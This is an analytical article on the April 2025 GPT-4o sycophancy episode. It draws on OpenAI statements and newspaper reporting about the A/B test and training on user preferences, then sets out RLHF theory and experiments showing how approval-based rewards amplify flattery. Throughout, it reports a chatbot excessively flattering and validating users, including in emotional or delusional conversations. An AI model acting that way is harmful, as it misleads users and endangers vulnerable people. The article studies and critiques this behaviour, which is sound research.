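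The statement is also vague about feedback. OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback since the rollback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it described neither change. Other commitments were more concrete:

- ChatGPT would remind people to take breaks during long sessions, starting that day.
- When a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, the model would help them think the question through and leave the decision to them.
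- More than 90 physicians from over 30 countries had helped OpenAI write criteria for evaluating complex conversations.

OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. The app shows the break reminder as a pop-up, so users could see it even while the model was following the April guideline against bringing conversations to a close.

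The next changes were in the Spec itself. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with a list of "red-line principles". There, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and that customization and personalization in ChatGPT would never override a principle above guideline level. In April, the sycophancy rule had been one step above that level. If it was still there, the promise would prevent a preset personality, or a stored memory that a user enjoys compliments, from overriding it, although the user could still ask for flattery outright. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

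By March 2026 the Spec also had a section called "No other objectives". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) summarizes it as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This fills part of the gap in the April version, but somebody has to decide what counts as "non-beneficial", such as whether a lonely user's third hour of conversation is good for them, and OpenAI has a financial interest in the answer. The commitment also concerns how OpenAI optimizes responses, so the company could honor it in training and still choose between two finished versions by how often users came back.

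OpenAI published a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, alongside the March post. The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, and OpenAI says it uses separate, more targeted tests for sycophancy. OpenAI also reports that compliance has improved from model to model.

### Stated intent and practice

OpenAI says the Spec is a target, usually set up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec. Because it can remove a mismatch without changing the model, the dated versions of the Spec matter to anyone checking its record.

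The 11 April version is good evidence of what OpenAI said it wanted. The company had publicly rejected flattery two weeks before it released a flattering model, which makes it harder to argue that the flattery was official policy. But the document cannot show whether anyone considered the rule when setting the reward weights or deciding to launch.

Evidence of how models behave in practice has to come from their conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance. The study, which Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

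## What employees told reporters about the launch

Employees later told two newspapers part of the story of who at OpenAI had favored the April update and who had doubted it. OpenAI had left this out of its posts. For a November 2025 New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some had the company's permission to talk, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

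The Wall Street Journal published two reports that deal more with how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) draws on accounts from people who had worked on the model. The Journal doesn't name them or say how many there were. The other report, which Mint reprinted in February 2026, adds a few details. The Journal discloses that its owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI.

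The Times conducted 40 interviews, but it cites between one and four people for its main claims about the launch, and nobody for a few. Parts of the account are therefore less well supported than the total makes them look.

### How return rate became a measure of success

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after working at Dropbox and Instacart, to help it develop products that would make money. He oversaw the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Until then, researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and Turley recalled them asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?"

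The Times reported, without naming a source, that return rate had become an important measure by April 2025, but OpenAI does not dispute this. Company spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended the measure, and OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

That July, Turley said on OpenAI's own podcast (2025) that time spent in ChatGPT is "very much not the thing we optimize for", because someone who gets an email written faster needs less of it. He did care about long-term retention, such as whether a user comes back three months later. The employees who spoke to the Times described a much shorter-term measure, whether people came back daily. OpenAI released HH about four weeks after GG, so an A/B test of HH could hardly have shown who would still be using it in three months.

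Turley also argues that OpenAI's business model protects it against sycophancy. According to Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a set of unsigned notes on an interview from that August, he said that a company selling subscriptions has no incentive to maximize time in the product. This does distinguish OpenAI from a company that sells advertising, but subscriptions depend on renewals, and a customer who enjoys being flattered may renew as readily as one who gets good advice. In the same notes, Turley attributes roughly a third of retention to model improvements, so he evidently sees model updates as one way to bring people back.

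### How HH won its A/B test

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted to improve the model's science and coding, as well as vaguer qualities such as intuition. They gave the handful of versions that scored highest for intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. Four unnamed employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

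The Times does not report the size of either lead. OpenAI had already confirmed that users in the test seemed to like the new version.

Choosing a winner this way can make ChatGPT more flattering even if nobody trains a model to bring users back. Suppose five candidates do equally well on science and safety but praise users to different degrees. Of the people who use the most flattering one, 61 percent return the next day, compared with 58 to 60 percent for the others. A manager who chooses by return rate would pick the most flattering candidate. Earlier rounds of testing would not have removed it, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Making more candidates would also raise the chance that at least one was unusually flattering.

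The Times places the vibe check after the A/B test. If that was the order, the Model Behavior team was judging a version that had already won the test, and objecting meant asking colleagues to give up a successful result. Neither the Times nor OpenAI reports whether the team also tried the runners-up. If one of them was less flattering and had done nearly as well, OpenAI could have launched it instead of choosing between HH and nothing.

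### The Model Behavior team's objection

One member of the Model Behavior team told the Times that HH had felt off to the team. According to the article, HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. All of these sources are anonymous, and the team member may be one of the three employees.

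The team could cite the Model Spec for only one of its complaints, the exaggerated validation, which broke the rule against sycophancy. The model's eagerness to keep talking was much closer to following the Spec, since under the guideline on being engaging, the model was not supposed to end a conversation before the user did.

The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a test result. OpenAI also wrote that it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of that discussion may have taken place in the channel. But readers of OpenAI's post would have concluded that the testers felt uneasy without knowing why, while the three employees said the testers had identified and named the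 problem.

The employees' version warrants caution. People often remember their own warnings as clearer than they were, especially once events have proved them right. The Times mentions the channel before it describes the decision to launch, but it doesn't say when the channel was created or whether the people who approved the launch had read it. It prints no reply from OpenAI on the point.

If the three are right about the timing, however, the launch is harder to defend. Managers can do little to investigate a vague feeling, but they can test for a named fault in an afternoon by showing HH and GG the same 50 bad business plans and comparing the praise. Georgetown Law's phrase "recognized issues" would then be fair, though it is too strong for what OpenAI itself admitted.

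### The decision and the return to GG

The Times writes, without citing anyone, that "performance metrics won out over vibes" in the decision to launch. OpenAI had already admitted as much. The article says Turley oversaw the update, but does not report that he approved the launch or overruled the team.

Turley did speak on the record about what followed. On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". According to the Times, the teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked. This is more definite than OpenAI's 2 May post, which said only that each of several changes may have played a part. The Times does not describe how the teams identified the cause, so they may have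 run an experiment or agreed on the most likely explanation.

OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Work on them had begun but was going too slowly. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

GG had a milder, or at least less conspicuous, form of the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI restored it because an older version would have lacked its gains in math, science and coding. The Journal's February report, in Mint, also says the model "remained sycophantic" after the rollback. Neither paper attributes the claim to an employee, and the Times relies at least partly on Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates.

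If Altman meant HH and GG, OpenAI went back to a version that its chief executive had publicly criticized the day before. OpenAI told users that the restored version had "more balanced behavior". That was probably true compared with HH, but OpenAI didn't tell them that GG also had a flattery problem. The reported reason for keeping GG resembles the reason for launching HH, because in both cases OpenAI accepted a fault in the model's manner to get measurable results.

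### Training on side-by-side preferences

The Journal's sources described another way OpenAI trained on user approval, which predated the thumbs reward and was probably much larger in scale. In December, Schechner and colleagues reported that millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers, and that OpenAI distilled the choices into training material for GPT-4o. People involved in the training said staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". The February report mentions millions of comparisons but not how quickly they accumulated.

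One person who had worked on the model summarized the procedure. "You are training a language model to copy the users", this person said, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". In more detail, it would work roughly like this:

1. A user asks whether a cover letter is ready to send. One answer calls it excellent, the other points out that its second paragraph repeats the first, and the user picks the compliment.
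2. OpenAI trains a reward model on a great many such choices, until it can predict which of two answers a user would pick.
3. The reward model's predictions then serve as scores for GPT-4o's new answers during reinforcement learning.

If users choose compliments only slightly more often than criticism, the reward model learns to score compliments slightly higher. Training can turn that small difference into a strong tendency to compliment users, because it keeps pushing GPT-4o toward whatever scores best.

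Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers, so LUPO would not have needed the unusual approach that Lambert suspected OpenAI of using for thumbs data. But the person who asked the question still chooses between the answers, which Schulman thought was the likely source of sycophancy.

One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that the model's effect on ChatGPT's popularity was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". Internal dashboards showed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers, and OpenAI promoted the figures to staff in company-wide meetings and on Slack. In the February report, people involved in training said GPT-4o helped produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

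The reports give no figures for these claims, and the "wow" comes from a single anonymous source. The number of daily users also differs from the return rate, because it rises both when new people sign up and when existing users come back more often. GPT-4o could work with images and sound as well as text, which must have attracted some people regardless of its manner. The reports do not separate LUPO's contribution from the other causes of ChatGPT's growth.

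LUPO seems to have done much less for the model's abilities. Several people who had worked on GPT-4o said that prerelease versions heavily trained on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, where OpenAI had entered one anonymously. LM Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two models and choose the answer they prefer.

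Visitors to LM Arena make the same kind of choice that LUPO trains a model to win, so the site is less of an outside check than it looks. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal "win rate" is based on similar comparisons. Strong results on both confirm that people liked the answers. Scores on the science and reasoning tests, which don't depend on anyone liking an answer, are better evidence of whether the model had become more capable, and those scores had hardly changed.

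GG's gains in math, science and coding do not contradict this, because they probably came from other parts of the March training recipe. Once all the changes were in a single model, OpenAI would have had to train again to remove the flattery and keep the gains, because reverting to an older version would have lost both.

People who had worked on GPT-4o said engineers kept using user signals in later updates because the model was so popular. They did so even though some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. The Journal does not report who gave the warnings, when, or to whom.

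Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, raised a similar concern on the record. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her evidence dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when many users of the companion app Replika were falling in love with chatbots built on OpenAI's technology. She tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. She therefore witnessed an early warning about emotionally vulnerable users, but not the arguments over LUPO.

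In its replies in the Journal, OpenAI did not deny that it trained on side-by-side preferences. The company said it had since adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, and a spokeswoman said it balances such feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing. By then, Altman had again asked staff for "better use of user signals" in his December 2025 "code red" memo.

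### Where the accounts differ

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Schechner and colleagues; Mint |
|---|---|---|---|
| User metric involved | Thumbs data as a new training reward; all three user metrics in the A/B test, with return rate covered only by the phrase "usage patterns" | Preferences and daily return in the A/B test; too much weight in training on exchanges users liked | Mainly side-by-side preferences, in training |
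| Was sycophancy named before launch? | Discussed as a general risk, but not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing | Yes, in a Slack channel, according to three employees | Staff warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe; no report that they named sycophancy |
| How far back did the problem go? | To the April update | At least to the March version | The March version was still sycophantic; training on user preferences began before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 |

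The accounts of user metrics are more consistent than they first appear. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on side-by-side preferences from the start, added thumbs data in April 2025, and then chosen HH partly for its return rate. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, confirmed on OpenAI's podcast that the company had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, and said the company uses a "very complicated mix of reward models". This supports Lambert's guess that a reward model was involved, though Chen did not describe the one for thumbs data.

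But OpenAI left side-by-side preferences out of its explanation of how the training went wrong. If the Journal's sources are right, user approval had been shaping GPT-4o for about a year, and the rollback undid only the latest addition. A reader of the May post might think instead that the company had added too much user approval in April and then taken it out.

None of the employees quoted in either newspaper claims that OpenAI trained the model directly on return rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* blurs this point, saying the Times investigation suggests that OpenAI "systematically optimized ChatGPT for maximum user retention", with return rates as "the decisive success metrics". The Times itself called return rate "an important measuring stick", and in its account the launch also depended on users' preferences.

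Return rate would also be hard to use as a training reward. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but whether someone opens ChatGPT tomorrow depends on dozens of answers and on whether they have work to do. Training on a choice between two answers is much easier, and flattery that wins such choices may raise the return rate anyway.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar exaggeration about the expert testers. It says OpenAI told them to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI's post mentions that some testers were concerned about tone and style, but it doesn't mention an instruction to focus on them.

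The accounts differ most on when the trouble began. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times on the record that the emails had alerted the company to behavior "we hadn't seen before". The emails came before the April update was finished, so they cannot have been about that version. The Decoder reported that by 26 April, the day after the rollout finished, Altman had acknowledged that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

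The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. The Times does not sort the cases by version, but HH was in general use for only about three days, so it can't explain a pattern that the Times says lasted through the spring and summer.

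How quickly OpenAI appears to have reacted also depends on the starting date. Chen said on the podcast that only a small fraction of the heaviest users had noticed the flattery and that the company had picked it up fairly early. That reasonably describes the four days between HH's first release and the start of the rollback. But if the count starts in March, when leaders had heard about the problem, the comparable end date is August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less.

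## Why optimizing for approval can produce flattery: the theory

OpenAI could have ended up with a flattering model without anyone there wanting one. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning shows how far training can magnify users' slight preference for compliments, and how much adding one reward can weaken another. A separate calculation about launches shows why an A/B test of a flattering model can give a company almost no warning.

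### How training changes the odds of an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, and researchers call these probabilities its policy. (This is unrelated to OpenAI's behavior policy.) Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn high rewards. Without a constraint, the model would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer to each question, even where the reward model had overrated that answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting policy, usually the one it had after supervised fine-tuning.

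A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small β "permits more aggressive reward optimization", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

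Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes roughly like this:

1. Training aims for the highest average reward minus β times the penalty. The penalty is the average, over the model's answers, of log(new probability / starting probability), known as the KL divergence.
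2. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That is possible only if reward − β × log(new probability / starting probability) has the same value for every answer.
3. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

Physicists knew the formula as the Boltzmann distribution long before chatbots existed, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Real training algorithms only approximate it.

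The exponential matters for flattery because it means small differences in reward can have large effects on behavior. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.1 more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7. If it scores 0.5 more, the factor is about 148.

### How a new reward dilutes an old one

In an invented example, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward signal and 0.6 on user feedback. The flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The weights on the two signals add to 1, and β is 0.1.

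With a weight of 0.2 on user feedback, the candid answer totals 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the flattering one totals 0.50. This 0.42 lead is 4.2 times β, so the candid answer becomes exp(4.2), or about 67, times as likely as the flattering one, whose probability falls to about 1.5 percent. The table shows the same calculation for two higher weights, and for weaker and stronger optimization.

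| Weight on user feedback | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattery at β = 1 (weak) | Flattery at β = 0.1 | Flattery at β = 0.02 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 40% | 1.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 46% | 18% | 0.06% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 51% | 57% | 82% |

The primary signal scores both answers the same way in every row, but its share of the total shrinks.

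Flattery also becomes a problem well before the flattering answer outscores the candid one. At a weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one, yet the model flatters about twelve times as often as it did at a weight of 0.2. A developer who checks only which answer scores higher would miss this increase.

Strong optimization is harmful only in the bottom row. In the other two rows, it nearly eliminates flattery because it magnifies whatever lead one kind of answer has over the other. A small difference in how a company combines rewards can therefore determine whether training harder makes the model better or worse.

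A new reward reduces the influence of the old ones even if their weights stay the same. Adding user feedback with a weight of 1 to a primary signal of equal weight shrinks the candid answer's lead from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the probability of flattery from about 0.25 percent to 5 percent.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta published weights of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with the version trained without hearts, the average helpfulness score was 4 percent lower with a heart weight of 0.1 and 16 percent lower with 0.3.

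In an A/B test, the same two versions received 9.7 percent and 28 percent more hearts. The version that users rewarded most scored worst for helpfulness, according to a separate reward model trained on expert annotations. Its answers were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

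The experiment by Han and colleagues shows the trade-off in a real product, with weights that anyone can read, but it differs from the invented example in two ways. They used each reward on its own set of prompts, so they never added up the scores for a single answer, and a bubbly tone is a milder fault than endorsing a delusion.

### When agreement begins to rise

Real models can give countless answers, so a more general condition is useful. Divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't, and let p be the probability that the model agrees before training. If optimization is weak, so that β is large, the effect of training follows from the formula in four steps:

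1. When x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + reward / β.
2. The probabilities must still add up to 1. After rescaling, the factor becomes about 1 + (reward − average reward) / β, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely.
3. Adding up the agreeing answers, their total probability grows by about p × (average reward for agreeing − overall average reward) / β.
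4. The overall average is a mixture of the two groups, so the growth equals p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing) / β.

The last expression is the covariance between agreement and reward under the starting policy, divided by β. Covariance measures how much the two vary together. When optimization begins, agreement rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. In the bottom row of the table, where the flattering answer leads by 0.03, the expression equals 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.0075 at a β of 1, which matches the rise from 50 to about 51 percent.

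The effect of rewarding flattery also depends on the starting policy. It does the most damage to a model that already flatters fairly often, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero when a model almost never agrees. If the flattering answer in the example had started at 5 percent instead of 50, training with a feedback weight of 0.7 and a β of 0.1 would have raised it only to just under 7 percent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the covariance condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and extend it to optimization of any strength. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model learned from people's judgments. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies, but its first theorem applies to any trait of an answer, including excessive praise.

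Under strong optimization, the covariance between agreement and exp(reward / β) determines whether agreement rises or falls, so a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections are clumsy and score 0, and the tenth is brilliant and scores 3. Agreement earns more on average, so at a β of 2 the share of agreeing answers rises from 50 to 55 percent. Under the stronger optimization of a β of 0.5, the brilliant corrections become so common that agreement drops to 15 percent. Likewise, a few flattering answers with enormous rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average.

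### From people's choices to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues also ask why a reward model would favor agreement. They consider reward models trained on pairs of answers, as in LUPO. Such a model can learn to score flattery above candor only when people compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user.

In these mixed pairs, whether the reward model scores agreement above correction on average depends on the average of the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times people choose agreement for each time they choose correction. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the remaining tenth are so absurd that they win only 1 percent of the time. People then choose agreement in about 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly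 negative because the absurd answers lose by such a wide margin. OpenAI's remark that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers therefore doesn't show whether its reward was higher on average for agreement or for correction.

In this part of the theory, Shapira and colleagues assume idealized conditions, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to capture them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They show that the link between raters' bias and the reward still holds when the reward model fits people's choices imperfectly, as long as the bias is large enough compared with the errors.

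Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to favor answers that share it. They did not test this conjecture. Schulman had suggested much the same after the April update.

Whether training on approval encourages flattery depends partly on whose approval the developer collects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of human choices and found that people preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and only 1.5 in another. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap reached 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), but raters in a dataset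 spanning five countries slightly favored the less validating answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often actual reward models score agreement above correction, using quiz questions to which a user adds a wrong guess or an unfounded challenge. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

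The researchers then increased the optimization pressure without further training. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised version it started from.

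These results support the predicted direction, but the reward still favored correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in style as well as in agreement. A wrong guess in a quiz is also very different from a user's claim to be a prophet.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common, and prove that the result stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. In the invented example, at a feedback weight of 0.7, the flattering answer leads by 0.03, so the penalty is also 0.03. Subtracting it makes the totals equal and lowers the flattering answer's probability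 from 57 percent back to 50 percent.

But the example started at 50 percent. The correction prevents training from increasing sycophancy and does not reduce what is already there, so it would be a weak remedy for a model that already flatters too much. It also requires detecting agreement automatically, which is difficult when a model agrees by implication or by leaving out an objection. If the detector misses these cases, they escape the penalty, and training can shift the model toward them.

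The proposal remains theoretical, though Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. They have not measured whether their smallest possible penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than cruder ones.

### What a positive A/B test reveals

Approval can also mislead a company that uses it only to decide whether to launch a model. In another invented example, a company has 1,000 candidate versions of a chatbot, of which 100 are sycophantic. Users like flattery, so 90 of the 100 do well in an A/B test. Users also like improvements, and 540 of the other 900 do well. Of the 630 versions that do well, 90 are sycophantic, or about 14 percent.

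The good result should have raised the company's estimate of the chance that the version was sycophantic slightly above the initial 10 percent. It showed that users liked the model but gave almost no evidence about why.

Now suppose that expert testers feel something is off in half of the sycophantic versions and a tenth of the sound ones. Among the 630 versions that passed the A/B test, they flag 45 sycophantic versions and 54 sound ones, so a flagged version has a 45 percent chance of being sycophantic. The testers miss half of the sycophantic versions, but their flag is still far more informative than the A/B test. A sycophantic version is five times as likely as a sound one to be flagged, but only one and a half times as likely to pass the A/B test.

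A flagged version is still slightly more likely to be sound than sycophantic. Whether to release it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that a company can design its A/B testing to keep the expected loss low. With these numbers, launching based on the A/B test alone makes sense unless a sycophantic release does more than six times as much harm as a sound release does good. Once a version is flagged, that threshold falls to 1.2 times.

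A direct test for sycophancy would be more informative than either the A/B test or the testers. If such a test caught 90 percent of sycophantic versions and wrongly failed 5 percent of sound ones, a flagged version would have a 94 percent chance of being sycophantic after failing the test and an 8 percent chance after passing it.

The 45 percent figure assumes that the A/B test and the testers make mistakes independently, which may not be true. If testers tend to object to unfamiliar but good versions that users enjoy, more of the flagged versions that pass the A/B test will be sound. In the extreme case, all 90 sound versions that testers flag would also pass the A/B test, and the probability would fall to a third.

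Users may also favor flattery less than the example assumes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a user study in which participants did not rate two sycophantic assistants significantly higher than an ordinary one. If users rate both kinds of model alike, a positive test gives no evidence about flattery. But the participants gave lower ratings for respect and satisfaction to an assistant instructed to put accuracy first, so a company that relies on approval might reject a more candid model.

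*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a launch rule that combines tests for improvement with tests for deterioration, so that a gain on one measure doesn't obscure a loss on another. Such a rule would help with sycophancy only if at least one measure tracked it. Thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and return rate could all improve in a flattering model.

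### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites the popular version as a famous adage, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For ChatGPT, the regularity is that users tend to click thumbs-up on good answers. Once OpenAI rewards the clicks themselves, training favors any answer that earns them, whether or not it is good.

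Researchers usually distinguish four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric is only partly related to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. If a company chooses the most popular of several candidate models, part of the winner's lead may come from flattery. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind to correct, with the sort of probability calculation used in the launch example.

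In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization moves a system outside the range where the metric was reliable. Good answers are often a little warm, and a user who approves of one may be responding to both its warmth and its quality. That is no reason to expect a model with ten times as much warmth to be better still.

Causal Goodhart arises when a metric and a goal are correlated but raising the metric does not advance the goal. At Meta, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tended to give hearts as they ended a conversation. The model trained most heavily on hearts used the word in 2.8 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent. In one conversation, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more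 likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week. That correlation does not guarantee that a model trained to collect hearts will retain more users.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that deliberately manipulates the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its own models as too weak to do this but raises the possibility that later systems might. Nothing published about the April update suggests that this happened, and the other three mechanisms are enough to explain flattery.

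The damage from optimizing a flawed metric depends on how often the metric is badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak if the errors follow a bell curve. If huge errors are common enough, quality can fall as scores rise among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the simplifying assumption that errors are unrelated to quality, and found that this does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values are rare. For ChatGPT, the damage would depend on whether users rate flattering answers slightly too highly or rate some of them far above their quality.

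### The numbers OpenAI has not published

The theory shows that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could make a model flatter them. Whether it did so in April 2025 depends on OpenAI's unpublished reward weights, how candid and flattering answers scored on each reward, and how strongly the company optimized the model. The same change in one weight can have a trivial or disastrous effect, depending on the other values. OpenAI also has not said whether its training closely follows the standard theoretical model.

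The launch calculation is just as sensitive. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Chance of sycophancy after a positive A/B test | After a positive test and a tester's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14% | 45% |
| Only 2 percent of versions are sycophantic | 3% | 13% |
| 30 percent of versions are sycophantic | 39% | 76% |
| Testers flag 30 percent of sound versions | 14% | 22% |
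| Sycophantic and sound versions pass the A/B test equally often (60 percent) | 10% | 36% |

The testers' flag raises the probability considerably in every row, so there was good reason to listen to them whichever row is right. Whether to hold back the launch depends on the row, since a quick investigation might have been enough at 13 percent, but a release would have been reckless at 76 percent.

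OpenAI may not have known these rates itself. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, well-calibrated results require a starting probability estimated from many past experiments. OpenAI had only five major GPT-4o updates to learn from, and no sycophancy test to show which had made the model flattering.

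## Controlled experiments on user feedback and flattery

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's reward weights, but they can train smaller models on user approval and see what they learn. They can also give people a flattering chatbot and measure its effects. None of the experiments below used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so their relevance to the April update depends on how closely each setup resembles millions of people rating answers to their own questions.

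### Hired raters and a slight preference for agreement

Eighteen months before the update, researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of flattery in the choices of paid raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a statistical model to the crowdworkers' choices:

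probability of choosing answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

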